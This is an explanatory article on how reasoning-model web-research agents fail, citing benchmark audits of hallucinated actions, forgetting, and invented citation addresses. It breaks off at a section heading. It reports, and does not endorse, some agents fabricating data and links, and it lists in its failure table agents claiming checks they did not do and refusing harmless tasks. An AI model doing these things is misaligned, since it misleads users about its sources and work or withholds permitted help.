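# How reasoning language models fail as autonomous web-research agents

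## What does a web-research agent do, and what counts as a failure?

A web-research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web, reads pages and decides what to do next, stopping when it has an answer or a finished report. The newer agents run on reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering or acting. *Deep Research*, a survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the agent's work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and writing the answer. It contrasts such agents with retrieval-augmented generation, an older arrangement in which software fetches passages from a prepared collection and the model answers from those. An agent picks its own searches and can change course after reading a page. This makes it useful for questions that no single page answers, but also creates many more points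 at which a run can go wrong.

### Reasoning models and earlier models

Every language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Before reasoning models, developers mostly followed this with training on examples that people had written or preferred. A model trained this way, such as GPT-4 Turbo, answers directly. Users could get it to write intermediate steps with a prompt like "Let's think step by step", but its developers had not trained it at length on whether such steps led to right answers.

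The Chinese company DeepSeek described the newer method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental model, R1-Zero, its researchers skipped the human examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. They used problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and simple rules scored every attempt on two things only: whether the final answer was correct, and whether the reasoning sat inside the required tags. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to each attempt's "advantage":

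advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a chain of thought that reaches the right answer through a bad step is reinforced as strongly as a sound one.

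Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, although the training did not reward length, and it started to check its work and try alternatives. But its text was hard to read, and it did less well at writing and open-ended factual questions, which are close to what web research demands. To address these weaknesses, DeepSeek added human-style examples and further rewards, producing the released model, R1.

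OpenAI applied the approach to browsing. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on research tasks, some with a known answer and others with a rubric, graded by another reasoning model. Whether such a grader penalises a badly sourced sentence presumably depends on whether the rubric covers sourcing.

### The loop

The standard form of the loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who worked with earlier models. Their agent alternates between a thought (a note in plain language about what to do), an action (such as a search) and an observation (whatever the action returns). One turn of this loop is a step. When the agent chooses its action at step *t*, it has in front of it the context

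c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

that is, every observation *o* and action *a* so far. A thought counts as an action that changes nothing in the outside world. It brings back no observation and simply joins the context, where it can guide later choices. The original agent had only three other actions: search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a string on the page, and finish with an answer.

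Yao and colleagues found that access to sources changed how a model failed. They read 50 failed runs of their agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and 50 failures of the same model reasoning without tools. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the agent's. Of the agent's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

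A reasoning model already thinks before each output, so a separate thought stage is redundant and can even do harm. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, a benchmark of web-research tasks with human-worked answers, found that reasoning models often rejected a prompt asking them to generate a thought. The team therefore removed that stage for these models, which instead read the latest observation and think as they select an action. Models that accepted both versions did no worse without the separate stage.

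The scaffold is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, loop and memory handling. In this benchmark, the scaffold gave each agent tools for searching Google and reading pages, and limited each run to 50 actions. A run's trace is its full record, containing the tool calls, the pages returned, the final answer and the model's thoughts when they are visible, which they often aren't with reasoning models.

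### One question, step by step

The same benchmark includes the question of how many accounts belonging to International Masters and Grandmasters, the two highest titles in chess, chess.com reported closing in 2024. The benchmark classifies the answer as a number that does not appear on any page but that an agent can derive from published information. The run below is an invented example that assumes the site publishes its figures in monthly posts.

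The agent starts by planning to look for an annual total. Its first action is a search query, perhaps "chess.com titled player account closures 2024". The scaffold sends this to a search engine and returns a list of page titles, addresses and short snippets. None of the results contains an annual total, but one links to a post about March. The agent opens it and finds counts for all closures, for closures of titled players, and for each of the two chess titles it needs. It records the counts for those two titles. It now has reason to think that there is one post per month, so it revises the plan and looks for the other eleven. Once it has all twelve, it adds up the counts, judges that it can stop, and writes a short report with the total and a link to each post.

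The agent could not have planned this at the start, because it learned about the monthly posts only by reading one. Shi and colleagues call fixing all the queries in advance parallel planning, and choosing them step by step sequential planning. Parallel planning is faster, but it treats sub-questions as independent when they often are not.

An agent can easily get even a question this simple wrong. If it gets each month right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all twelve right only 54% of the time. Agents can also stop too early. On one task that required a sum, Bosse and colleagues saw GPT-4 Turbo find a single number in the series and report it as the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, spotted a pattern in the web addresses and went through them one by one.

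### Why long runs strain the context window

Between steps, a model retains only the text that the scaffold includes in its next input. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. It is measured in tokens, which are word fragments averaging roughly four characters in English. By the end of the chess run, the context may contain the instructions, a dozen lists of search results and a dozen web pages. The page-reading tool in Bosse and colleagues' scaffold could return up to 65,536 characters at a time, or around 16,000 tokens. Twelve pages of that length would total nearly 200,000 tokens.

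Commercial runs are longer. Google estimates in its developer documentation (*Gemini Deep Research agent*) that a typical task takes about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens, and that a demanding one on the more thorough version of the agent takes up to 160 searches and 900,000 tokens. Google expects 50–70% of these tokens to come from a cache, which suggests that much of the text passes through the model more than once, so the context window need not hold the whole run's total at once.

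As a run grows, the scaffold can keep everything, which leaves the model to find one figure in a very large amount of text, or it can summarise and delete. Shi and colleagues treat consolidating, updating and forgetting as ordinary parts of an agent's memory management, and each can discard the wrong thing. For example, a summary of the March post that keeps the number for all titled players but drops the split by title loses the information needed to answer the question.

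### Deep research products

Commercial web-research agents that write long, cited reports are called deep research products. Google announced its product on 11 December 2024 in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). After the user approved a research plan, the agent searched and read for a few minutes, then wrote a report with links. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an earlier model in the sense used here. OpenAI launched its product, also called deep research, on 2 February 2025. It used a version of the reasoning model o3 and took 5 to 30 minutes per report, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

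Both products have since moved to newer models. ChatGPT's version switched from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 in February 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*). By late November it used OpenAI's latest models by default and let users edit the plan, restrict the sources and interrupt a run (OpenAI help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*). *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) introduced two Google agents for developers in April, a faster one and a more exhaustive one, and both can search private data as well as the web. Many of the most detailed audits tested systems from 2025, so their figures may not hold for the current ones.

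### Where a run can fail

In its launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its agent sometimes made up facts, could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. A wrong total is the most obvious failure, but an agent can also get the total right and mislead the reader about where it came from or how thoroughly the agent checked it. The table uses the chess example to show the main failures, roughly in the order they could arise.

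| Failure | Meaning | In the chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | The agent declines a harmless task | It treats a question about closed accounts as a request for private information and never searches |
| Unproductive planning | Searching or reasoning that brings the answer no closer | It keeps rewording a query for an annual total that does not exist |
| Lost information | The agent fails to use something it has already found | It reads the March post early on and leaves March out of the sum |
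| Belief over evidence | Trained knowledge overrides what the agent has read | It keeps a total it "remembers", although the posts contradict it |
| Fabrication | A claim that nothing the agent retrieved supports | It cannot find September and fills in a plausible number |
| Invented address | A cited web address for which there is no sign that the page ever existed | It guesses the September address from the pattern of the others and cites it |
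| Misattribution | A claim attached to a source that does not support it | It links the June figure to the July post |
| Report of work not done | The agent describes checks or steps that it did not carry out | It writes that it read all twelve posts after opening nine |
| Missing abstention or poor calibration | The agent does not admit that it lacks an answer, or its stated confidence does not match how often it is right | One month is missing, and it gives the total as certain |

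One of these failures can lead to another. If September drops out of the context, the agent may invent a figure for it and cite a real link. A reader who opens the link will see that the page does not support the number. To tell whether the number came from another page or was made up, the reader would also need to see what the agent retrieved.

### Three ways of measuring failure

The easiest way to grade an agent is to compare its final answer with a known one. When the answer is a single number, Bosse and colleagues score it 1 or 0. For lists, they often use recall, the share of the reference items that the agent found. They sometimes combine recall with precision, the share of the agent's items that are correct, into an F1 score, equal to 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). These scores make it easy to compare models, but an agent can score well even when it reached the right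 answer badly. Yao and colleagues read 50 successful runs by an agent and 50 by a model without tools, and found made-up facts or reasoning in 6% of the agent's runs and 14% of the other model's. Answer keys also go out of date. OpenAI found that its test of facts about people overstated its research agent's error rate, because some of the "wrong" answers were more current than the key.

Long reports seldom have an answer key, so evaluators check the citations instead. They split the report into claims, open each link, and check whether the page exists and supports the claim. Most published rates of fabrication and misattribution come from some version of this method, which works on any product that shows its sources. But it reveals little about what the agent missed. For example, a report that omits one of twelve monthly posts can still cite the other eleven correctly.

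Auditing the trace, or going through the run step by step, is the most direct way to catch repeated searches, forgotten findings and false accounts of the work. It can also expose faults that don't appear in the report. For example, outside testers of OpenAI's first deep research model saw references in its chain of thought to tools it did not have.

Trace audits are laborious, though, and hard to automate. Bosse and colleagues used o3 as the auditor and got acceptable accuracy only by asking about one type of failure at one step at a time, which cost more than running the agents. When they asked models to list any issues in a trace, the models missed most of the real problems and raised many false alarms. They trusted the automated checks for just three failures: hallucinated actions, repeated tool calls and forgotten information. Access to traces is also limited. ChatGPT shows users an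 activity history, and at launch OpenAI had a second model summarise the chain of thought, so outside researchers can audit most fully the agents they build themselves. These may not behave like the products that most people use.

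## How do reasoning models compare with earlier models in recorded runs?

Reasoning models mostly score higher at web research than earlier models, but switching a model's thinking on or off has made little difference to its score. Reasoning models and earlier models also fail in somewhat different ways. Some of these differences are clear per step but disappear over a whole run, because the models take different numbers of steps.

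Most of the evidence comes from FutureSearch, a start-up that sells AI-assisted research and forecasting. Its researchers built their own agents, so they could swap models and keep the traces.

### An early reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Later that month, Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) compared it with earlier models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*. They gave the agents eight tasks like those analysts do for clients, such as estimating how many people in China have a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year. The stronger models ran in four scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, one that kept an explicit plan, one that delegated subtasks to other agents, and one that did both. Half of each score was for the final answer and half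 for progress along the best strategy the agent tried.

Averaged over all four scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.26, o1-preview 0.23 and GPT-4o 0.16. When only the best scaffold for each task is counted, o1-preview leads Claude by 0.41 to 0.39. But that lead depends on the task about Chinese incomes, where o1-preview scored 0.94 and Claude 0.67. Without that task, Claude leads by 0.34 to 0.33. Mühlbacher and colleagues noted that o1-preview occasionally did a task superbly and was otherwise mediocre. On the income task, it planned its search using prior knowledge that the Chinese government tends to publish average incomes for each fifth of the population.

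Its worst results came in the scaffold with an explicit plan and no delegation, where it averaged 0.11, against 0.25 to 0.29 in the other three. Judging by the traces, this may be because it sometimes answered without searching. It did so when it listed forecasts of Bitcoin's price and when it said the first survey of antibodies to the 2009 swine flu took "Approximately 5 months" to appear. When asked for original sources on relations between China and Russia, it immediately returned a list of links. The claims beside the links were correct, but only one link was real.

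Earlier models made things up too, sometimes for other reasons. On the task about China and Russia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the research but saved only its conclusions. When it had to cite sources, it had no links, so it invented them. GPT-4o inserted fake income data into one analysis and calculated statistics from it. Each agent attempted each task only once, so we can't tell from the study how common these failures are.

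### How Deep Research Bench works

In May 2025, Bosse and colleagues expanded this work into Deep Research Bench, with 89 tasks of eight types.

| Type of task | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find a number | 18 | Total recalls of medical devices in one US risk class |
| Find a dataset | 12 | Yearly counts of US stock market flotations since 1980 |
| Find the original source | 11 | Where a statistic about clicks on phishing links came from |
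| Validate a claim | 12 | Whether a typical ChatGPT query uses ten times the energy of a Google search |
| Derive a number | 10 | Months until a freely available model beat Google's PaLM on a standard test |
| Gather evidence | 9 | How hard the problems in a mathematics benchmark are |
| Populate a reference class | 10 | Working satellites hit by accidental high-speed collisions |
| Compile a dataset | 7 | US software developer jobs by year, 2019–2023 |

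About 40% of the tasks were based on work for clients. For another 25%, the team took a published analysis, blocked the agent from opening it, and asked the agent to reproduce its conclusion. The team invented the rest.

To validate a claim, the agent gives a probability, and its score depends on how close it comes to a human analyst's:

score = 1 − |agent's probability − analyst's probability| ÷ max(analyst's probability, 1 − analyst's probability)

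If the analyst's estimate is 10% and the agent's is 40%, the agent scores 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. These tasks were a poor measure of research skill, since models with no tools averaged 0.61 and agents with the live web averaged 0.62. Tasks that involved deriving numbers or gathering evidence were much better measures, because models without tools could do almost nothing on them.

The team also built a frozen copy of the web so that later models would face the same evidence. For each task, their software ran many searches in advance and stored the pages, typically 10,000 to 110,000 depending on the type of task. When an agent searches, the system sends the query to Google, discards any result it has no stored copy of, and has a small model write new snippets from the stored text. The agent then reads the stored pages. Every agent may fail if the collection lacks a crucial page, and the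 task becomes too easy if it lacks the misleading pages that a live search would return. Bosse and colleagues therefore tested every model on the live web as well.

Every model ran in the same simple agent, except that the team removed the separate thought stage for reasoning models. Each model attempted every task twice. The prompts described the task in a few sentences and did not urge the agent to be thorough, so the scores reflect the models' default behavior.

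### Scores with and without reasoning

| Model | Kind | Live web | Frozen web |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning, thinking on | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning, thinking off | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Earlier | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning, thinking off | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning, thinking on | 0.40 | 0.36 |
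| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small | Earlier | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Earlier | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | Earlier | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Bosse and colleagues estimate that the highest realistic score is about 0.8, because some answers are subjective and the grading contains errors. They think a smart generalist with ample time would reach it. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 0.27, and o3, from April 2025, scored 0.51. The best agents therefore closed about 45% of the gap to 0.8 in a year: (0.51 − 0.27) ÷ (0.80 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45. After reading many of the traces, the team felt that this figure slightly overstated the progress.

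Reasoning training can't explain all of the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to o3. GPT-4.1 counts as an earlier model here because it had no reasoning training, though the version tested is dated only two days before o3's. It scored 0.15 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on the live web and 0.17 points higher on the frozen web, well over half of o3's gains of 0.24 and 0.23 points. The rest of the gain might come from reasoning or from any other difference between GPT-4.1 and o3.

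Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash allow a closer comparison because users can turn their thinking on and off. Thinking raised Claude's score by 0.01 on the live web and 0.05 on the frozen web. It lowered Gemini's live score by 0.01 and raised its frozen score by 0.02. These differences could easily be chance. An average over 89 tasks can have a standard error of up to 0.05, though comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of the noise. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and o3 is too large to be easily explained by chance.

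This comparison also tests only two ways of getting a trained reasoning model to think. With thinking off, the scaffold still prompted the model to write a thought before each action, and the model kept its reasoning training. Bosse and colleagues take the near-tie as evidence that prompted thoughts are about as good as those from the built-in mode. They also limited Claude's thinking to 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, so a larger allowance might have helped more.

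The researchers interpret their results as weak evidence that reasoning training brought incremental progress in web research rather than a sudden leap. That seems fair, especially since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored well below GPT-4.1.

### Failures per step

For the trace audit, o3 checked between 16 and 32 runs for each of six models, counting Claude's two modes separately. It looked for three faults in the agent's actions:

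- A hallucinated action contains information that appears nowhere earlier in the trace, such as the title of a report the agent has never seen.
- A repeated call is the same as, or very similar to, one the agent has already made.
- Forgotten information means that the agent could have acted better by using something already in the trace. For example, it searches for an article although it already has the link.

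The faults can overlap, since searching twice for the same article may count as both repetition and forgetting. The fault rates don't measure whether the final answer contains invented claims. The table gives Bosse and colleagues' rates per step, followed by the expected number of faults per run, which is the rate multiplied by the average number of steps.

| Model | Steps per run | Hallucinated actions: per step | Per run | Repeated calls: per step | Per run | Forgotten information: per step | Per run |
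|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 | 0.159 | 0.65 | 0.044 | 0.18 | 0.115 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 10.5 | 0.011 | 0.12 | 0.198 | 2.08 | 0.090 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.1 | 0.019 | 0.25 | 0.293 | 3.84 | 0.356 | 4.66 |
| Mistral Small | 10.1 | 0.039 | 0.39 | 0.107 | 1.08 | 0.162 | 1.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 10.8 | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.236 | 2.55 | 0.111 | 1.20 |
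| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 14.4 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 2.52 | 0.171 | 2.46 |

DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in about 16% of its steps, eight times GPT-4 Turbo's rate. Reasoning training alone can't explain this, because Claude's rate was 1.4% with thinking on and with it off. R1's particular training may have contributed. DeepSeek rewarded R1's experimental predecessor for solving self-contained problems, which never required the model to take a name or a link from a page. The audit method could also have inflated R1's figure. Bosse and colleagues did not log reasoning models' thoughts, so the auditor could not see whether an unfamiliar detail in a search had a basis in the chain of thought. But this was also true of Claude with thinking on, and its rate was low.

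With thinking on, Claude repeated calls more often per step than with it off (0.236 against 0.175) and forgot information less often (0.111 against 0.171). Bosse and colleagues conclude that thinking models are more likely to keep trying something that has failed, and non-thinking models are more likely to lose track of important findings. Nobody has tested the possible explanations for these differences. Claude may have repeated more calls with thinking on because the reasoning behind an action apparently did not carry over to later steps, so the agent had to work out again what had gone wrong. With thinking off, the agent's written thoughts stay in the context, including any note that an approach has failed. Built-in thinking may reduce forgetting by helping the model search its history before it acts. Claude's runs were also shorter with thinking on, which left less to forget.

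The differences in repetition and forgetting between Claude's two modes could be due to chance. Together, the two modes supplied only about 400 to 800 steps. Even if every step were independent, the differences would be around 1.5 to 2.4 standard errors, which is borderline for ruling out chance. The uncertainty is greater than that because one agent stuck in a loop adds many repeated calls at once. R1's hallucination rate is so much higher than the others that the small sample is unlikely to explain it.

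The audit also left out o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, so it gives no failure rates for the highest-scoring model or the strongest earlier one. When the team read traces by hand, though, they saw o3 search repeatedly for a made-up identifier of a government document that did not exist. All the leading models sometimes put very long queries in quotation marks, which makes Google search for the exact phrase and return nothing.

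### Failures per run

A person who asks an agent for an answer is affected by failures across the whole run. Claude made about 2.5 repeated calls per run in either mode, because with thinking off it repeated itself less often per step but took a third more steps. The gap in forgetting is wider per run than per step, with 1.2 instances per run with thinking on and 2.5 with it off.

DeepSeek-R1 has 0.65 hallucinated actions per run, between two and three times GPT-4 Turbo's 0.25, which is a smaller gap than the eightfold difference per step. If hallucinations occurred independently, about half of R1's runs would contain at least one, against a little over a fifth of GPT-4 Turbo's. R1 also has the fewest repeated calls and the least forgetting per run, but this is hardly a strength, because an agent that stops after four steps has little chance to repeat or forget anything. R1's score of 0.31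 suggests that it often stopped before finishing the task.

These figures apply only to runs of about the length tested. Bosse and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hallucinate more at later steps in a run (correlation 0.48), though the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Deep research products can make a hundred searches or more, so multiplying these rates by the number of steps in such long runs could give badly wrong estimates.

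### Which failures go with low scores

Bosse and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how well each of the three kinds of failure predicted an agent's score, holding the other two constant.

| Failure | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten information | −0.843 | 0.014 |
| Hallucinated actions | −0.653 | 0.055 |
| Repeated calls | −0.165 | 0.626 |

Forgetting was the strongest predictor and the only one that was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The regression's intercept, the value it predicts when all three inputs are zero, was −2.142. That makes no sense for a score between 0 and 1, so the team presumably rescaled the scores or the failure rates first. The coefficients show the direction and relative strength of each relationship, but not its size in benchmark points.

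The weak result for repeated calls is plausible. Running the same search twice wastes a step, but an agent with 50 actions available usually has steps to spare. An agent that forgets a figure it needs may never get the answer.

Together, the three failures explained very little of the variation in scores. The regression's R-squared, the share of that variation it accounts for, was 0.093 on the data used to fit it and 0.129 on separate test data. Roughly nine-tenths of the variation therefore came from other things, such as the difficulty of the task, stopping too early or trusting a poor source. The link between forgetting and lower scores also doesn't show that one causes the other, because hard tasks may lead to both more forgetting and worse answers. Bosse and colleagues suggest a direct test, which they left for later work. It would correct one of these errors in a run and let the agent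 continue from there to see whether its answer improves.

### The same model in a different scaffold

A model's results also depend on the software around it. Bosse and colleagues tested eleven commercial products on the 66 tasks that did not require blocking a web page. ChatGPT with o3 and web search came first, ahead of OpenAI's deep research product, which also used a version of o3. It also did noticeably better than o3 in the test agent.

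A commentary on the results (FutureSearch, 2025) attributes part of ChatGPT's success to the way it checked its findings before answering. OpenAI may have encouraged this through its instructions to the model, and had probably trained o3 to use its own search tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, did better in the test agent than in Anthropic's products, which apparently could not read PDFs at the time. The two models were nearly level in the test agent, but a comparison of the products alone would have put o3 well ahead.

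Bosse and colleagues are not confident that ChatGPT's lead over their o3 agent would hold up in a larger sample. They ran each product only once per task. When ChatGPT offered two answers, the testers always picked the correct one, an advantage the test agent did not have. The team doesn't report how often this happened.

Scaffolds do not always matter this much. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information into hierarchies, ran the same models in two scaffolds, ReAct and Deep Agents. For the six models tested in both, average scores were only one or two points out of 100 higher in Deep Agents. In ReAct, those models' scores ranged from 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, both scaffolds are general-purpose, and neither comes with a model that its developer trained for it, as OpenAI may have done for ChatGPT. Differences between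 scaffolds may also be larger when one can read a type of document that the other can't.

The audit's failure rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore not hold for the same model in Anthropic's research product.

### Newer models

FutureSearch has continued to run Deep Research Bench on the frozen web. By June 2026 the benchmark had 169 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.553, closely followed by other Claude models and GPT-5.5 (0.540). On the same leaderboard o3 scored 0.452, so the best agents had improved on it by about 0.10. o3's original score of 0.51 isn't comparable with these scores, because FutureSearch has since changed both the tasks and the agent.

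Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.502, below Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.351 with a low setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks. Deep Research Arena's separate *Leaderboard* rates 15 models from 1,303 head-to-head matches, using the Elo system from chess. Claude Opus 4.6 is again first, with 1,205 points, but GPT-5.4 is third with 1,170, ahead of o3 at 1,160. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 4.6 would beat o3 in only about 56% of matches. The effort setting, the scaffold or the judging method could each explain why the two rankings disagree about GPT-5.4.

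FutureSearch's leaderboard no longer includes any earlier models, so the closest current equivalent to comparing a model with thinking on and off is comparing its effort settings. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* reported that high effort improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but lowered those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The claim in the title no longer held on the June leaderboard, where moving from low to high effort raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.487 to 0.540 and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.445 to 0.478. The value of extra thinking seems to vary between models, even those from the same company.

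FutureSearch has tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on a different benchmark, where agents research questions about future events and are scored on the accuracy of their forecasts. FutureSearch's leaderboard for Deep Research Bench reports scores, costs and running times, but not failure rates like those in the 2025 audit. The higher scores therefore do not show whether newer models hallucinate, repeat themselves or forget less often.

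## Why do agents cite pages that never existed?

A program can check whether a cited page exists without understanding the report, so invented addresses are easier to count than most other failures. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems from 2025. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of cited addresses did not load and had no archived copy.

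Agents probably generate many of these addresses as plausible text, as they do with other writing, instead of copying the address of a page they opened. But Rao and colleagues had only the finished reports, without traces, so they could not see where any particular address came from.

### Telling invented links from dead ones

A broken link doesn't prove that an agent made it up, because real pages often disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013–2023 are no longer accessible. They therefore checked each address in up to three steps:

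1. Software requests the page while presenting itself as an ordinary browser.
2. If the server returns an error or does not answer, the address counts as non-resolving. The exception is error 403 ("forbidden"), which many publishers send to automated visitors even when the page exists.
3. For each non-resolving address, the software searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages, for a copy from any date. If there is a copy, the page once existed and the link is dead. If there is none, the address counts as invented.

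The agent in the chess example might guess the address of the September post. If the guess is wrong, the page won't load and the archive should have no copy, so the test correctly labels the address invented. If chess.com published the post and later deleted it, the result depends on whether the archive saved a copy before the deletion.

The ten systems had answered questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English that is separate from FutureSearch's benchmark, despite the name. The paper reports a total of 53,090 addresses, but the ten systems in its results account for only 23,269. The larger figure presumably includes addresses from some of the 13 other systems in the collection, which the team excluded for lack of reliable data. For three of those, every address was marked as invented, with no record of whether the page had loaded.

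| System | Type | Addresses | Non-resolving | Dead | Invented (95% interval) | Invented per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plain search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% (1.7–4.4) | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plain search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% (2.4–4.1) | 0.6 |
| OpenAI deep research | Deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% (3.0–4.1) | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% (3.7–5.4) | 1.1 |
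| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% (3.8–5.9) | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Plain search | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% (3.0–7.7) | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Plain search | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% (4.7–10.5) | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini search | Plain search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% (6.0–11.4) | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o search | Plain search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% (6.2–11.6) | 0.3 |
| Google deep research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% (12.7–13.9) | 15.0 |

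The last column multiplies each system's rate of invented addresses by its average number of addresses per question. OpenAI's product cited 41.2 addresses per question, so about 1.4 were invented (41.2 × 3.5%). Google's cited 113.1, so about 15 were invented (113.1 × 13.3%). These are averages, and some reports may have contained many more invented addresses than others. If so, the true uncertainty would be larger than the intervals show, because their widths match a calculation that treats every address as independent.

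Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 addresses from three more models, which answered questions that experts had written in 32 fields. The share that did not resolve was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and Claude's rate reached 17.4% in healthcare. These figures are weak evidence of how often models invent addresses, because the team took the addresses from the data that the search tools returned, not from the written answers, and reported no separate rate of invented addresses. Many of the failures probably came from out-of-date search indexes or from live sites that blocked the checker.

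### Does deep research make invention more common?

The two deep research products together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with plain search. But the combined rate mostly reflects Google's product, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the pair's addresses. OpenAI's product had a lower rate than six of the eight plain-search systems.

Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its addresses with plain search, while Google's deep research product, running on the same model, invented 13.3%. At OpenAI, the deep research product had the lower rate, at 3.5%, compared with 5.4% to 8.8% for the company's four plain-search systems. Something in how Google built its product probably raised the rate, but long research runs don't necessarily have this effect.

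Reasoning models don't stand out as a group either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, had the lowest rate, and a product running on a reasoning model had the highest. But OpenAI's deep research, based on the reasoning model o3, had a lower rate than all four of the company's earlier models with search. No two systems in the test differed only in reasoning training, so the results can't isolate its effect.

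### Where the addresses might come from

Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine patterns from the pages it has retrieved into plausible new addresses. Many sites build their addresses from regular parts, such as a section name, a date and a hyphenated title, so an agent that has seen several can write another in the same style. The team also suggests that errors may build up over many retrieval steps, and that OpenAI's product may do better because it cites only pages it has visited.

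They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and they could not test it without access to the products' internal workings. It fits the gap between Google's two systems, but so do other explanations.

An agent may have read the right page and then lost its address, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the study by Mühlbacher and colleagues. A scaffold that summarises pages and drops their addresses could cause the same problem during a long run. The agent may also have answered without searching, as o1-preview sometimes did in the same study. Or it may have miscopied the address, since one wrong character is enough to break it.

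An older test of AI search tools supports the idea that finding a page and giving its address are separate abilities. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and address. They chose excerpts that led to the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that 154 of the 200 citations from xAI's Grok 3 led to error pages. Grok often made up an address even when it had identified the right article. The researchers did not check an archive, but most of these failures were probably not dead links, because the articles were so easy to find.

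None of the roughly 109 non-resolving addresses from OpenAI's four plain-search systems had an archived copy, whereas 65% of those from OpenAI's deep research product did. Rao and colleagues reason that a system citing pages it had retrieved would sometimes cite one that had since disappeared. The lack of archived copies therefore suggests that the plain-search systems wrote these addresses without retrieving them. That is plausible, but a result of exactly zero in all four systems could also have a technical cause. For example, if the links carried tracking tags, an archive search for the exact address might miss a saved copy.

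Traces could help separate these explanations. An invented address that closely resembles one the agent retrieved would suggest blending or a copying error. If the agent opened the right page but later cited a wrong address for it, it probably no longer had the correct address when it wrote the citation. An address on a site that appears nowhere in the trace more likely came from the model's training.

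### Are the true rates higher?

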